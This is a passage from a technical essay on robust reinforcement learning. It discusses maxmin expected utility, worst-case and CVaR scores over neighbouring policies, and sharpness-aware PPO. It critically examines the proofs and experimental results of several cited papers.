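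Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that preferences can be represented by this formula, for some u and some C, exactly when they satisfy five conditions. Three are standard in choice theory: the decision-maker can rank all options consistently, small changes in probability don't cause jumps in the ranking, and an option that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall. The other two are more specific. Certainty-independence requires that if f is better than g, it stays better when a lottery mixes each with the same sure outcome. Uncertainty aversion requires that if f and g are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. In the second urn, for example, tossing a coin to decide which colour to name guarantees a one-half chance of winning, whatever the proportions.

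To apply this to policies, let the unknown state be the error that the machine will make, and let the utility be the nominal return of the policy actually carried out. If C contains every probability distribution over errors within ρ, the distribution with the lowest average return puts all its weight on the worst error, so the value is W. If C contains only one distribution, the value is A. W is therefore the maxmin expected utility for a designer who knows only the maximum size of the errors.

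Designers often know more than that. If the designer knows that the dial misses by no more than 0.05 on average, the lowest average return over all distributions with that property is 8.0 at the narrow peak and 7.9 at the broad one. These equal the averages under uniform errors, because the loss at each peak is proportional to the size of the miss. Here a cautious designer who knows only a limit on the average miss should choose the narrow peak. The theorem doesn't determine how large C should be, because it derives C from the decision-maker's preferences. It also doesn't imply that the minimum is an accurate forecast, since someone may reasonably choose as if the worst distribution were true and still expect to do better.

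*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a small learning system that uses a version of this rule. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of decisions for agents whose models may not include the real world. Such an agent averages over uncertainties with known odds and takes the worst case over the others, which are called Knightian uncertainty. Aryal and colleagues argue that the real world is too complex for any feasible set of models to contain it, so a Bayesian learner may become confident in a wrong model.

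One test by Aryal and colleagues offers two options with unknown chances of a reward, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The chances may change at every step, so past results don't help predict them. The maximin agent chooses the second option, which guarantees at least a 0.4 chance of a reward. The Bayesian agents in the comparison are each certain of one extreme combination of chances, and some of them choose the first option. But as Aryal and colleagues acknowledge, a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also choose the second, so the test mainly shows the danger of choosing a bad prior.

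Another test shows both the benefit and the drawback of caution. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, and the other does so with probability 0.3. In risky worlds, but not in safe ones, the first arm also occasionally gives a loss of 1,000. Regret is how much less expected reward an agent gets than it would from the best choice.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret |
|---|---|---|
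| 99% | Maximin | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Maximin | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.4 |

The Bayesian agents in this table always took the action with the highest expected reward. In the risky setting, the maximin agent matched the well-informed Bayesian and avoided the disaster that the misinformed one suffered. In the safe setting, the maximin agent had about a hundred times the Bayesian's regret. Each choice of the worse arm there adds 0.4 to the regret, so a regret of 39.6 corresponds to 99 such choices.

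The regrets also imply that each pull of the trapped arm in a risky world adds 9.6 to the regret on average. Ignoring what the agent might learn, averaging favours the cautious arm once the probability of a risky world exceeds 0.4/(0.4 + 9.6), or 4 per cent. A Bayesian with even a moderate suspicion of a trap would therefore behave much like the maximin agent. The two rules differ when the designer is confident that the world is safe, and which one does better then depends on how well founded that confidence is.

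### Compromises

*Robust Successor Features* (2026) calls worst-case analysis "overly pessimistic" because it treats the environment as an opponent. The paper also mentions less conservative methods that use only part of the uncertainty set. A common measure of this kind is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst fraction q of outcomes. At q = 1 it is the ordinary average, and as q approaches zero it approaches W. For the dial with uniform errors of up to 0.1, CVaR is 6 + 2q at the narrow peak and 7.8 + 0.1q at the broad one.

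Li, Zhou and Bilmes (2024), in *Tilted Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, use a smoother compromise, which gives every neighbour some weight but gives more to the bad ones. Their method minimises a training loss, and the equivalent score for return is

−(1/t) · log E[ exp(−t · J(π′)) ]

This quantity equals the average return when t is zero and approaches the worst-case return W as t grows. For small t, it is roughly the average minus t/2 times the variance of return in the neighbourhood. The method reportedly outperformed SAM on a range of image and text tasks, which suggests that using only the worst neighbour leaves out useful information about the others. There is also a proof that some finite t above zero gives the tightest bound on error for new data. These results concern classifiers, not the return of deployed policies.

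| Score, with errors of up to 0.1 | Narrow peak | Broad peak |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| CVaR, worst half | 7.0 | 7.85 |
| CVaR, worst tenth | 6.2 | 7.81 |
| Tilted score, t = 1 | 7.40 | 7.90 |
| W | 6.0 | 7.8 |

The averages are so close that a little caution (a q of about 0.95 or a t of about 0.15) reverses the ranking. At a radius of 0.06, CVaR ranks the narrow peak higher for any q above about 0.25. The designer still has to choose q or t, as well as the radius and the distribution.

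Both compromises fit Gilboa and Schmeidler's framework. CVaR is the lowest average over all distributions that make no error more than 1/q times as likely as the stated distribution does. The tilted score allows any distribution but adds a penalty of 1/t times its KL divergence from the stated one. *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs* (2023) replaces a fixed limit on how far the dynamics may differ from the model with the same kind of penalty.

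The name "soft-robust" also refers to a plain average. *Soft-Robust Actor-Critic Policy-Gradient* (2018) puts a fixed probability distribution on the uncertainty set of a robust MDP and scores a policy by its average return over the models in the set. *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2020) distinguishes static criteria, which average the returns of fixed models, from dynamic ones, which average the transitions before calculating the return. The two can give different results. Suppose a cart runs down the middle of three lanes, and at each of two steps an error pushes it one lane to the left or right with equal probability. Every cart leaves the track if each one always drifts in the same direction, but only half do if the direction is redrawn at each step. For carts that always drift the same way, a dynamic criterion would therefore put the chance of leaving the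 track at one half, when it is actually certain.

Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, compared the worst case with an average in nine simulated control tasks. At each update, one learner used the lowest estimated value over three altered versions of the physics, such as three pole lengths in the pole-balancing task, and another used the mean. They tested the policies on versions that neither learner had seen. The worst-case learner beat ordinary training in all nine tasks. The averaging learner beat ordinary training in eight but did not outperform the worst-case learner.

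This result favours the worst case as a training objective, at least when the test conditions differ substantially from the nominal ones. The tests used increasingly large changes, including poles of 2.0, 2.2 and 2.3 metres, rather than random draws from the three training versions, so the average was taken over the wrong distribution. The policies also differed qualitatively, with a simulated walker dragging one leg after worst-case training but walking with a regular gait after ordinary training.

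### Do neighbours correct the optimizer's curse?

The worst-case return over nearby policies avoids the optimizer's curse when the model is right and the only errors are in implementation. When the estimates of return are themselves wrong, the effect of considering neighbours depends on how much of the error the neighbouring policies share.

Take again the hundred policies that all have a true return of zero, where the best estimate is too high by 2.51 on average. Suppose each policy has 25 neighbours, also with true returns of zero, and the designer scores the policy by the mean of their estimates. If the errors are independent with standard deviation 1, the mean has a standard deviation of 1/5, and the winner's score is too high by only 0.50. If the neighbours all share one error, the mean is no better than a single estimate, and the winner's score is still too high by 2.51. In general,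 if any two neighbours' errors have a correlation of c, the variance of the mean over n neighbours is

c + (1 − c)/n

With c = 0.5 and n = 25, the overestimate is about 1.8. Even an unlimited number of neighbours would reduce it only to about 1.77.

If the errors come from random variation between simulation runs, the designer can do as well by running the original policy 25 times. Neighbours provide extra information when repeated runs reproduce the same error but a slightly different policy does not produce it. This happens when a policy exploits a peculiarity of the simulator that works only at exact settings.

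Taking the minimum of the 25 estimates lowers the score but doesn't remove the effect of selection. The minimum for one policy averages about −1.97, and the highest minimum among the hundred policies averages about −0.9. Selection therefore still raises the winner's score by more than 1, but taking the minimum lowers it by more, so the designer underestimates a return that is really zero. With about seven independent neighbours the two errors would nearly cancel, but only by coincidence, because the number needed depends on how many policies the designer compares.

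Keeping the best neighbour would bring the curse back, because it again means searching over noisy estimates. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* avoids this when it compares population-based search methods. It evaluates the policy whose weights are the mean of the population's, instead of the best member. The evolution strategies in that study also average during training, moving the weights in a direction that raises the estimated mean return of randomly perturbed copies.

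In high dimensions, the minimum is better than the average at finding narrow faults. Suppose a policy with 10,000 parameters scores highly only because it exploits a simulator fault, and it can no longer do so if its weights move by 0.01 in one particular direction. A random error of length 0.1 typically moves them by only 0.001 in that direction, so nearly all random neighbours exploit the fault too, and the average stays high. A true worst-case search at the same radius can move the full 0.1 in that direction and will find the drop. Searching for the worst direction makes W too pessimistic about random errors, but it also makes W more sensitive to a narrow fault that the optimiser has exploited.

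Neither score detects an overestimate that extends across the whole neighbourhood. Suppose the model of the dial is right near x = 1 but overestimates every return between 3 and 5 by 5. The real return at x = 4 is then 3, but at a radius of 0.1 its average is 7.9 and its W is 7.8. At a radius of 1, W at x = 4 is 6, twice the real return. W at x = 1 is 0, although a machine that hits its target would return 10 there. As with the rotten board, widening the radius makes the mistake worse, in this case because the model's error is smoother than the real peak.

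## How is the worst case found for a neural network, and what does a flat result prove?

The designer can find the worst neighbour of a dial setting by checking every setting within the radius, but a network policy with 10,000 weights has far too many neighbours to check. The designer can instead follow the gradient to one bad neighbour or try many neighbours at random, but neither method is certain to find the lowest return.

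### Sharpness-aware training

Lee and Yoon follow the gradient. They combine SAM with PPO, which alternates between running the current policy and adjusting its weights so that actions that turned out better than expected become more likely. Write θ for the policy's weights and L for the training loss, which is low when the return is high. Each round has six steps:

1. Run the policy and record its states, actions and rewards.
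2. Estimate the advantage of each action.
3. Compute g, the gradient of L at θ.
4. Move the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises L fastest, to θ + ρg/‖g‖.
5. Compute the gradient of L at this new point.
6. Go back to θ and take an ordinary training step from there, using the gradient from step 5.

The loss in the algorithm is missing the minus sign from the paper's definition of L. As printed, step 4 would find a good neighbour and step 6 would make the policy worse, so the omission is presumably a misprint.

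For a small radius, the gradient in step 5 is approximately the gradient of

L(θ) + ρ · ‖g‖

where ‖g‖ is the steepness of the loss at θ. The method therefore lowers the loss and its steepness together. At the exact top of a smooth peak in return, the steepness is zero whether the peak is narrow or broad, so step 4 has no direction to follow. The method can still tell the two apart in practice, because noise in training keeps the weights slightly off the top, and there a narrow peak is steeper.

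Lee and Yoon used a radius of 0.008 for HalfCheetah and Walker2d, two simulated two-legged robots, and 0.01 for Hopper, which has one leg. These neighbourhoods are so small that a single training update can take the policy outside them. The policy networks have three hidden layers of 64 units, or roughly 10,000 weights, so a change of length 0.01 spread evenly over the weights moves each by only 0.0001. At Lee and Yoon's learning rate of 0.0003, one update can move each weight by about 0.0003, a total length of up to 0.03.

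To choose the radius, they trained policies on Hopper with five different radii and measured the return under noisy actions. The best value was 0.01, although a later passage in the same appendix lists 0.05 as the best. Radii of 0.001 and 0.005 gave little improvement over plain PPO, and radii of 0.05 and 0.1 made training unstable and lowered the return considerably. The radius in this method is therefore a training setting chosen because it works well, not an estimate of how large the real errors will be.

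The method computes two gradients per update instead of one, which in theory doubles the work. Lee and Yoon measured the time per iteration in seconds:

| Task | PPO | SAM with PPO | Printed ratio | Ratio of the times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1.22 | 1.5 | 1.83 | 1.23 |
| Hopper | 0.13 | 0.23 | 1.76 | 1.77 |
| Walker2d | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

The printed ratio for HalfCheetah does not match the printed times, so at least one is wrong. Lee and Yoon report an average increase in time of about 61 per cent, which is close to the average of their printed ratios. If the times are correct, the average increase is 40 per cent. On Hopper, training to an average return of 3,000 took 590 seconds, compared with 547 for plain PPO, so the extra time is modest whichever average is correct.

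### What a single gradient step misses

Step 4 finds the exact worst neighbour if the loss is linear throughout the ball. Otherwise it may pick the wrong point. Suppose the dial with two peaks is set to 1.02, just past the top of the narrow peak, and the radius is 0.25. The return falls to the right, so the gradient step goes to 1.27, where the return is 2.54. But the worst neighbour is on the other side, at 0.77, where the return is 1.54. The step also jumps over a dip at 1.19, where the return is 2.38.

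This error can only make the estimate of W too high, because every neighbour returns at least W. A designer who treats the lowest return found as a guarantee may therefore promise too much. Taking several smaller steps, or starting from several points in the ball, usually finds a worse neighbour, but it cannot prove that no worse one exists.

Noise in the gradient adds to the problem. Lee and Yoon estimate each gradient from 64 recorded steps. If the noise is three times as long as the true gradient and perpendicular to it, the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true gradients is 1/√10. Where return changes linearly, a step based on the estimate then lowers return by less than a third as much as a step of the same length based on the true gradient.

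PPO's loss also only approximates the return. It evaluates new weights on the states that the current policy visited, and the approximation is good near the current weights. But if a change of weights makes a robot stumble, it reaches states outside the data, and the loss does not include the rewards the robot would miss there. The designer has to run the neighbouring policies in the simulator to compute W itself.

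### Sampling neighbours

The alternative is to perturb the weights at random many times, run each perturbed copy, and take the lowest return. This needs no gradient, and the copies can run in parallel, but it has two opposing biases.

Suppose a policy with 10,000 weights has a nominal return of 100, and the return changes linearly with the weights, so that W at the chosen radius is 95. The worst loss is then 5, but the return of a random neighbour at the edge of the ball typically differs from the nominal return by only a hundredth of that, or 0.05. The lowest true return among 1,000 such neighbours averages about 3.24 standard deviations below the nominal return, or 99.84, which reveals about 3 per cent of the worst loss. Finding a neighbour with half the worst loss by random sampling would take more than 10⁶⁰⁰ samples.

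Suppose each estimate also has a random error with a standard deviation of 2, because the simulated runs differ. The lowest of the 1,000 estimates then averages about 93.5. This is close to the true W, but nearly all of the drop is noise. A policy whose return did not vary between neighbours would get the same score. This is the optimizer's curse in reverse, because the search picks the neighbour with the unluckiest runs.

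The designer can remove the second bias by evaluating the lowest-scoring neighbour again with fresh runs. In this example, the new estimate would average almost exactly 100. It is an unbiased estimate of that neighbour's return, but it is even further from W than the noisy estimate was. So reducing the noise can make the estimate of W worse unless the search also improves.

A less extreme statistic, such as the radius at which half of the copies fail in *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution*, avoids much of the difficulty because it depends on typical neighbours and not on the single lowest estimate. Because PPO moves along gradients, that study also checked whether its neighbourhood was wider along its updates than in random directions. The neighbourhood was equally narrow in both for PPO, but about twice as wide along the updates for a variant that resets inactive units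 in the network. A width measured in one set of directions may therefore not hold in another, even when neither set was chosen by searching for the worst direction.

Random sampling works best when bad neighbours are common. If one neighbour in ten makes a robot fall, a sample of 64 will almost certainly include several. If one in 1,000 does, a sample of 64 will include none 94 per cent of the time, and a sample of 1,000 will include none 37 per cent of the time.

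### How sharply nearby networks differ

For walking robots, return often changes much less regularly between neighbouring policies than it would on an even slope, where the differences are small and predictable. In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) took 600 policies from different stages of training with PPO, SAC or TD3. They applied 1,000 alternative training updates to each policy, each computed from a different batch of data, and ran the resulting policies for 1,000 steps. The simulator and the policies were deterministic, and every run began in the same state, so the differences in return came entirely from the weights.

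Many policies with similar average returns had very different neighbourhoods. Nearly every update to some policies left the return almost unchanged, while up to about 10 per cent of updates to others cut it to less than half of its most common value. Rahn and colleagues compared successful and failing runs from the same neighbourhood and found that the robots in both usually collected rewards at the same rate until the failing one made a sudden misstep. The walker then fell and its run ended. The HalfCheetah got stuck in a position that earned little reward, though it sometimes recovered.

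These missteps are a problem for gradient methods, because the slope of the return can be gentle up to the point where the robot falls. They are also a problem for W, because if the neighbourhood contains a single update that causes a fall, W is the return of that fall. A policy that fails after one update in ten and a policy that fails after one in 10,000 may therefore have the same W, although most designers would much prefer the second.

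Rahn and colleagues instead use CVaR, usually the average return over the worst tenth of the updates. They also considered the probability of a large drop, but a policy that always performs badly does well on that measure because it has no good return to lose. Their stabilising procedure estimates CVaR before and after each proposed update and rejects the update if CVaR falls too far. After 40 training steps, this procedure had reduced the probability of large drops by more than ordinary TD3 had.

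They also trained new networks to copy TD3 policies. The copies' average returns were similar to the originals', with correlations from 0.75 to 0.995 on four tasks. The correlation for the probability of a large drop was 0.98 on HalfCheetah but only 0.22 on the walking task. Two networks can therefore perform about equally well and still differ in how easily an update makes them fail, as expected if fragility depends partly on how the weights represent the policy.

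Testing every update in this way takes a lot of computation. In *Moments Matter*, Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) look for a signal that takes less, using the critic, the part of PPO that predicts returns. They train it to predict the whole distribution of returns from each state, and penalise states where that distribution has heavy tails. The table gives the standard deviation of return after a single update, averaged over ten training runs.

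| Task | PPO | PPO with rejected updates | Penalty on heavy tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 106 | 89 | 77 |
| HalfCheetah | 265 | 370 | 413 |
| Hopper | 234 | 207 | 58 |
| Walker2D | 799 | 643 | 196 |

The penalty reduced the spread by about 75 per cent on Walker2D but increased it on HalfCheetah. Jabs and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on how well the ordinary critic predicts the effect of an update. Its predictions correlated with the actual returns at 0.74 on HalfCheetah but only 0.20 on Walker2D. Four tasks are not enough to establish this explanation. Still, searching for bad neighbours with the critic alone is unwise, because the low correlation on Walker2D means it would often identify the wrong ones there.

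### Why a tiny change can matter so much

Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, explain part of this roughness with chaos theory. In a chaotic system, paths that start close together move apart exponentially, while discounting reduces the importance of later differences, also exponentially. If the paths separate faster than discounting can offset, a very small change in the weights can change the return a lot.

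Suppose a marble starts on top of a hill, and its distance from the top grows by 10 per cent at each step, up to a maximum of 1 at the bottom. The policy has a single weight, w, which adds a push of size w at every step, and the reward is 1 minus the distance. With w = 0 and γ = 0.99, the marble stays on top and the return is 100. If w is one millionth, the marble reaches the bottom after about 121 steps and the return is about 67. If w is one billionth, the return is still only about 84, so making the error a thousand times smaller reduces the loss by only about half.

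With γ = 0.9, the same push of one millionth lowers the return by less than 0.001, because the rewards after 121 steps hardly count. The return is smooth near w = 0 if the growth factor times γ is below 1 and has a sharp point there if the product is above 1. In the example, the products are 0.99 and 1.089.

Wang and colleagues prove a general version. Let λ be the rate at which nearby paths separate, so that a gap grows by a factor of e to the power λ at each step. If λ is greater than −log γ, the change in return for a small weight change of length ε is at most a constant times

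ε^(−log γ / λ)

The power is then below 1, so this limit allows the return to be too jagged to have a gradient. The return isn't jagged in every such problem, since it would be smooth if every state earned the same reward. When runs have a fixed length and the physics is smooth, the return always has a gradient, but the return may be so steep that any practical step goes far past the region where the gradient is accurate.

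They also use sampling to test whether a gradient search is worth trying. The designer samples neighbours at several distances and plots the logarithm of the variance in return against the logarithm of the distance. The slope should be about 2 if the return is smooth. It was 1.98 for a pendulum and below 1 for the acrobot, a two-jointed pendulum known for chaotic motion. The networks had random, untrained weights, so the results show how rough the physics can make the return, but not how rough it is around a good policy.

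The training loss may not show the roughness. Block, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, studied behaviour cloning, in which a network learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. They made the task easy, with 1,000 long demonstrations and no randomness in the physics or the expert. The loss fell smoothly, but the return still jumped up and down, even between consecutive updates. They then moved one network's weights in small steps along two gradient directions and averaged 20 runs at each point. The loss changed almost linearly, while the return varied erratically.

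Changing the network's design or adding standard regularisation did not stop the swings. Keeping a running average of the weights during training did, and larger batches and a falling learning rate helped to a lesser extent. Block and colleagues trace the swings to small random errors in each update, which have little effect on any single action but whose effects build up over a run.

The same problem could arise in step 4 of Lee and Yoon's method. PPO's loss differs from the behaviour cloning loss, but both score actions one step at a time on recorded states. A neighbourhood where PPO's loss is flat could therefore still contain policies that fall over.

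Lee and Yoon checked the flatness of their policies after training. On HalfCheetah the largest curvature was 276 with SAM and 15,193 without it, and on Walker2d it was 272 with SAM and 7,240 without. The difference on Hopper was much smaller, 81 with SAM and 131 without. They also plotted the return along random directions, and the surfaces look flatter with SAM. These results suggest that the training worked as designed. However, curvature describes only the area very close to a point, and a plot along random directions can miss a narrow drop in return, just as random samples can.

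### From flat weights to disturbed actions

Suppose that a search was perfect and the return really is flat at radius ρ. This directly protects a machine whose weights contain errors of that size, such as the chip that stores each weight imprecisely. Lee and Yoon claim more. Their Proposition 1 states that a flat policy is also robust to disturbed actions, with a tolerance Δ that satisfies

Δ ≤ ‖M‖ · ρ + terms of order ρ²

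Here M is the Jacobian of the policy's average action with respect to its weights, and its norm ‖M‖ is the largest factor by which a change in weights can be scaled into a change in action. As printed, the formula gives only an upper limit on the tolerance, so even a policy that could withstand almost no disturbance would satisfy it. The proof, however, treats Δ as equal to the right-hand side, which would make the formula a guarantee.

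In the proof, a weight change ε shifts the average action by about Mε, which has length at most ‖M‖ · ρ. Changing the weights by ε therefore has the same effect on the return as shifting the actions by that amount. Since the policy is flat, the return stays the same.

The argument is sound up to this point, but it covers only the action shifts that some weight change produces. Some short shifts may be impossible to produce with a small weight change, so it does not follow that the return stays the same for every shift of length up to ‖M‖ · ρ, as Lee and Yoon conclude.

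For example, suppose a machine runs once and has two actions, a fan speed that does not affect the return and a valve opening that does:

return = 10 − 100 · |valve − 1|

The fan speed is the weight w₁, and the valve opening is the weight w₂, which the network caps at 1. At w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 2, the valve unit is saturated (stuck at the cap). No weight change of length up to 1 alters the return, because w₂ stays at 1 or above and the fan speed has no effect on it. The policy is therefore flat at a radius of 1. The Jacobian's norm is also 1, since the fan speed changes one for one with w₁. According to the proof, no action shift of up to 1 should lower the return. But if the valve sticks at 0.95, the return drops from 10 to 5.

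The cap makes the example exact, but smooth units behave almost the same way. Lee and Yoon's networks use the tanh function, whose output levels off at 1. Its values at 9 and 11 differ by about three parts in a hundred million, so changing a unit's weights barely changes its output while its input stays in that range.

The missing condition concerns the smallest singular value of M, written σ, which is the factor by which weight changes can shift the action in the direction that responds least. If σ is positive, every action shift of length up to σρ comes from some weight change of length up to ρ, apart from terms of order ρ². In the valve example, σ is zero. If a policy has two actions with factors of 10 and 0.1, flatness at a radius of 0.1 protects against shifts of up to 0.01 in every direction, rather than up to 1 as stated in the proof.

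Even this is enough only for a single state. Because disturbances can vary from step to step, one weight change must produce all the required shifts together. To check this, one would stack the Jacobians for all the states that the disturbed machine visits into a single matrix and take σ from that. If each of n steps can have a shift of length β, the combined shift can be as long as β√n, so the guarantee covers only

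β ≤ σρ/√n

For a Hopper run of 1,000 steps with three motors, 10,000 weights would have to control 3,000 separate shifts. This is conceivable with that many weights, but σ is very small because consecutive states are nearly identical and a network tends to give nearly identical actions in them. Pushing left in one state and right in the next would require a large change in the weights. Even if σ were as large as 0.1, Lee and Yoon's radius of 0.01 would guarantee only shifts of up to 0.00003, far below the noise of up to 0.5 that they add to actions in their tests. If a run returns to exactly the same state, no single weight change can produce two different shifts there, so σ is zero.

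Lee and Yoon discuss the opposite problem, that deep networks may have very large Jacobians, and list common practices that keep them small, including penalties on large weights and bounded units such as tanh. A small Jacobian makes the policy's actions less sensitive to its weights, so flatness at a given radius covers smaller action shifts. Training can therefore make the return insensitive to the weights by making the actions insensitive to them, which does not help a robot whose motors slip.

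The inequality in the proof does establish the reverse claim, that robustness to action shifts implies flatness in weight space. If the return stays the same under every sequence of action shifts of length up to Δ, it also stays the same under any weight change shorter than Δ/‖M‖, where ‖M‖ is the largest norm over the visited states, because such a change produces only shifts within that limit (again ignoring higher-order terms). A policy that fails under a small change in weights must therefore also fail under some small disturbance of its actions, but a flat result does not prove that the policy is robust to such disturbances.

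A flat policy may also be a poor one. Lee and Yoon's definition of a flat maximum does not require it to be the highest maximum, although they remark that a flat maximum directly solves the problem of finding the policy with the best worst-case return under disturbed actions. For example, a robot that lies still whatever its motors do has a flat return and is robust to every small disturbance, but another policy may make it walk well and have a much higher W.

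Lee and Yoon offer only what they call an informal link between flatness and changes in the dynamics. They argue that altered transitions lead to different rewards, and that a flat maximum tends to keep its return when rewards change slightly. A rigorous argument would need the altered dynamics to act like a change of action in the model, and some weight change within the radius to reproduce that change of action. The detour with the rotten board fails the first requirement, although its return is perfectly flat in the model.

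## Does the estimate predict real performance better in experiments?

A direct test would find the nominal return, W at a radius chosen before any trials, and the deployed return for each of many finished policies. It would then compare how closely W and the nominal return predict the deployed return, and how well each ranks the policies. Some of the policies should have similar nominal returns but different values of W, because if both scores give the same ranking, the test can't show which ranks policies better. The test also needs many real trials. If a robot succeeds half the time, its measured success rate over ten trials has a standard deviation of 16 percentage points, so even a perfect score would seem to rank some policies wrongly.

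None of the experiments below does all of this. Some train policies so that nearby policies also perform well, then disturb the simulator, but don't calculate W. Others rank policies on a real robot, but take the worst case over something other than policies.

### Flat policies in disturbed simulators

Lee and Yoon compared ordinary PPO with a sharpness-aware version, which updates the weights using the gradient at nearby weights that perform badly. In a small demonstration, an agent had to reach a goal beyond two obstacles separated by a narrow gap. The PPO agent took the shortest route, close to the obstacles, while the sharpness-aware agent stayed farther away from them.

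The main experiments used HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, and added two methods designed for robustness. RARL (robust adversarial reinforcement learning) trains a second network to disturb the robot during training. RNAC (robust natural actor-critic) plans for the worst dynamics in an uncertainty set. Lee and Yoon trained every method from five random seeds and averaged 100 runs for each evaluation. They then added Gaussian noise to the actions, with a standard deviation of up to 0.5, and scaled the robot's torso mass by factors from 0.5 to 1.5 and the friction under its feet by factors from 0.4 to 1.6. The table shows the average return before and after one disturbance of each kind.

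| Disturbance | Task | PPO | RNAC | RARL | Sharpness-aware PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action noise of 0.2 | HalfCheetah | 4758 → 1469 | 5484 → 2014 | 4996 → 3412 | 6523 → 4949 |
| Action noise of 0.2 | Hopper | 3217 → 1467 | 3445 → 1321 | 2819 → 1645 | 3766 → 2312 |
| Action noise of 0.2 | Walker2d | 4883 → 607 | 4147 → 652 | 4020 → 764 | 5129 → 2033 |
| Mass × 1.2 | HalfCheetah | 4837 → 3865 | 5485 → 4844 | 6561 → 6016 | 6562 → 6210 |
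| Mass × 1.2 | Hopper | 3215 → 1556 | 3303 → 1759 | 3136 → 3078 | 3499 → 3508 |
| Mass × 1.2 | Walker2d | 4957 → 782 | 4373 → 741 | 4393 → 4343 | 5205 → 5284 |
| Friction × 0.88 | HalfCheetah | 4723 → 4774 | 5446 → 5422 | 6560 → 6516 | 6562 → 6539 |
| Friction × 0.88 | Hopper | 3075 → 1580 | 3653 → 679 | 3136 → 2161 | 3500 → 2728 |
| Friction × 0.88 | Walker2d | 4996 → 4756 | 4438 → 3844 | 4426 → 2828 | 5073 → 5134 |

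The sharpness-aware policies had the highest return after the disturbance in all nine rows. On HalfCheetah with noisy actions, they kept 76 per cent of their return, compared with 31 per cent for the PPO policies.

RARL came close to the sharpness-aware policies in several tests. Under noise, its return fell by 1,584 on HalfCheetah, compared with 1,574 for the sharpness-aware policies, and it fell less than theirs on Hopper. With the heavier torso, RARL lost only 58 on Hopper and 50 on Walker2d, where PPO lost more than half its return. Lower friction barely affected any method on HalfCheetah, and PPO improved slightly. When Lee and Yoon varied mass and friction together, the sharpness-aware policies did slightly worse than the others at extremely high friction.

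Results at one setting may not hold at the next. In a further test on Hopper, Lee and Yoon raised the torso mass by 30 per cent instead of 20. RARL's return then fell from 3,030 to 1,304, while the sharpness-aware policies' returns stayed above 3,500. But when they raised friction by 24 per cent, the sharpness-aware policies' return fell from 3,588 to 1,571.

Some of the figures also look unreliable. RARL's return on the undisturbed HalfCheetah is 4,996 in one row and about 6,560 in two others, although all three should be for the same simulator. With the higher figure, its loss under noise would be about 3,150, twice the printed loss. Lee and Yoon also repeated the comparison with TRPO, an older relative of PPO. For changed mass and friction, the TRPO results match the PPO results in every digit. The sharpness-aware TRPO results match too, except that one return differs by 2 and the HalfCheetah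 returns are exactly 1,000 lower. Two algorithms are very unlikely to produce the same averages, so this is presumably a copying error. That leaves only the TRPO results for noisy actions as a second confirmation.

### Higher returns before any disturbance

The sharpness-aware policies had a higher nominal return than the PPO policies in every row of the table. A designer who looked only at nominal return would therefore have chosen them in all nine cases, and would have been right each time. Choosing by flatness would have led to the same choices, so the comparison cannot show that flatness is the better predictor.

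With all four methods, there are six pairs in each row and 54 in total. The nominal return orders 41 of them correctly. Each of the 13 errors involves RARL or RNAC, which often did better or worse under disturbance than their nominal returns suggested. A neighbourhood score could have improved on the nominal return by ordering these 13 pairs correctly. But Lee and Yoon measured flatness only for PPO and its sharpness-aware version, and did not calculate W for any policy.

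The sharpness-aware policies also lost a smaller share of their return than the PPO policies in every row except friction on HalfCheetah, so their advantage was not only a higher initial return. But these results don't show whether flatness was the reason. Training that finds a better gait may also find a steadier one, and a steady gait would cope with a heavier torso whether or not the return is flat around the policy's weights.

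One rough check is whether robustness improved more in the environments where curvature fell more. Sharpness-aware training cut the largest curvature by a factor of about 55 on HalfCheetah, 27 on Walker2d and 1.6 on Hopper. The table below shows how much less of their return the policies trained this way lost than PPO policies did, in percentage points.

| Task | Curvature divided by | Action noise | Mass | Friction |
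|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 55 | 45 | 15 | −1 |
| Walker2d | 27 | 27 | 86 | 6 |
| Hopper | 1.6 | 16 | 52 | 27 |

Under action noise, the tasks with more flattening benefited more. Under changed mass, the task with the most flattening benefited least, and under changed friction, tasks with more flattening benefited less. This is weak evidence, because three tasks will fall into any particular order one time in six by chance. But it fits the theory, which connects flat weights more closely to disturbed actions than to changed dynamics.

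Two easier tasks separate flatness from nominal return more clearly, because both methods reached the same nominal return on each. They scored 500 in CartPole, where the policy balances a pole, and 200 in LunarLander, where it lands a spacecraft. When Lee and Yoon added noise to the network's raw scores for each action, PPO fell to 464 on CartPole and 175 on LunarLander, while the sharpness-aware version fell to 481 and 188. The sharpness-aware policies therefore lost about half as much return as PPO.

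This is the best evidence in the paper that a policy's neighbourhood matters apart from its nominal return, but it has limits. CartPole stops at 500 steps, so two policies can both score 500 even if one balances the pole much more firmly. Lee and Yoon also give no flatness measurements for these tasks. Adding a constant to the raw scores has the same effect as changing a few weights in the last layer, so this noise is closer than a slipping motor to the changes that sharpness-aware training prepares a policy for.

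Another experiment added noise to the rewards during training and tested the finished policies without it. On Walker2d, the noise lowered PPO's return by 2,576 and the sharpness-aware version's by 894. On Hopper, the drops were 205 for PPO, 128 for the sharpness-aware version and 131 for RARL. The noise averaged zero, so it didn't change any policy's expected return, or therefore W. The experiment thus measures how well each method learns from noisy data, and provides little evidence about how well W estimates deployed return.

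Lee and Yoon tuned the radius on Hopper with noisy actions, so the main table's result for that setting is probably somewhat too favourable.

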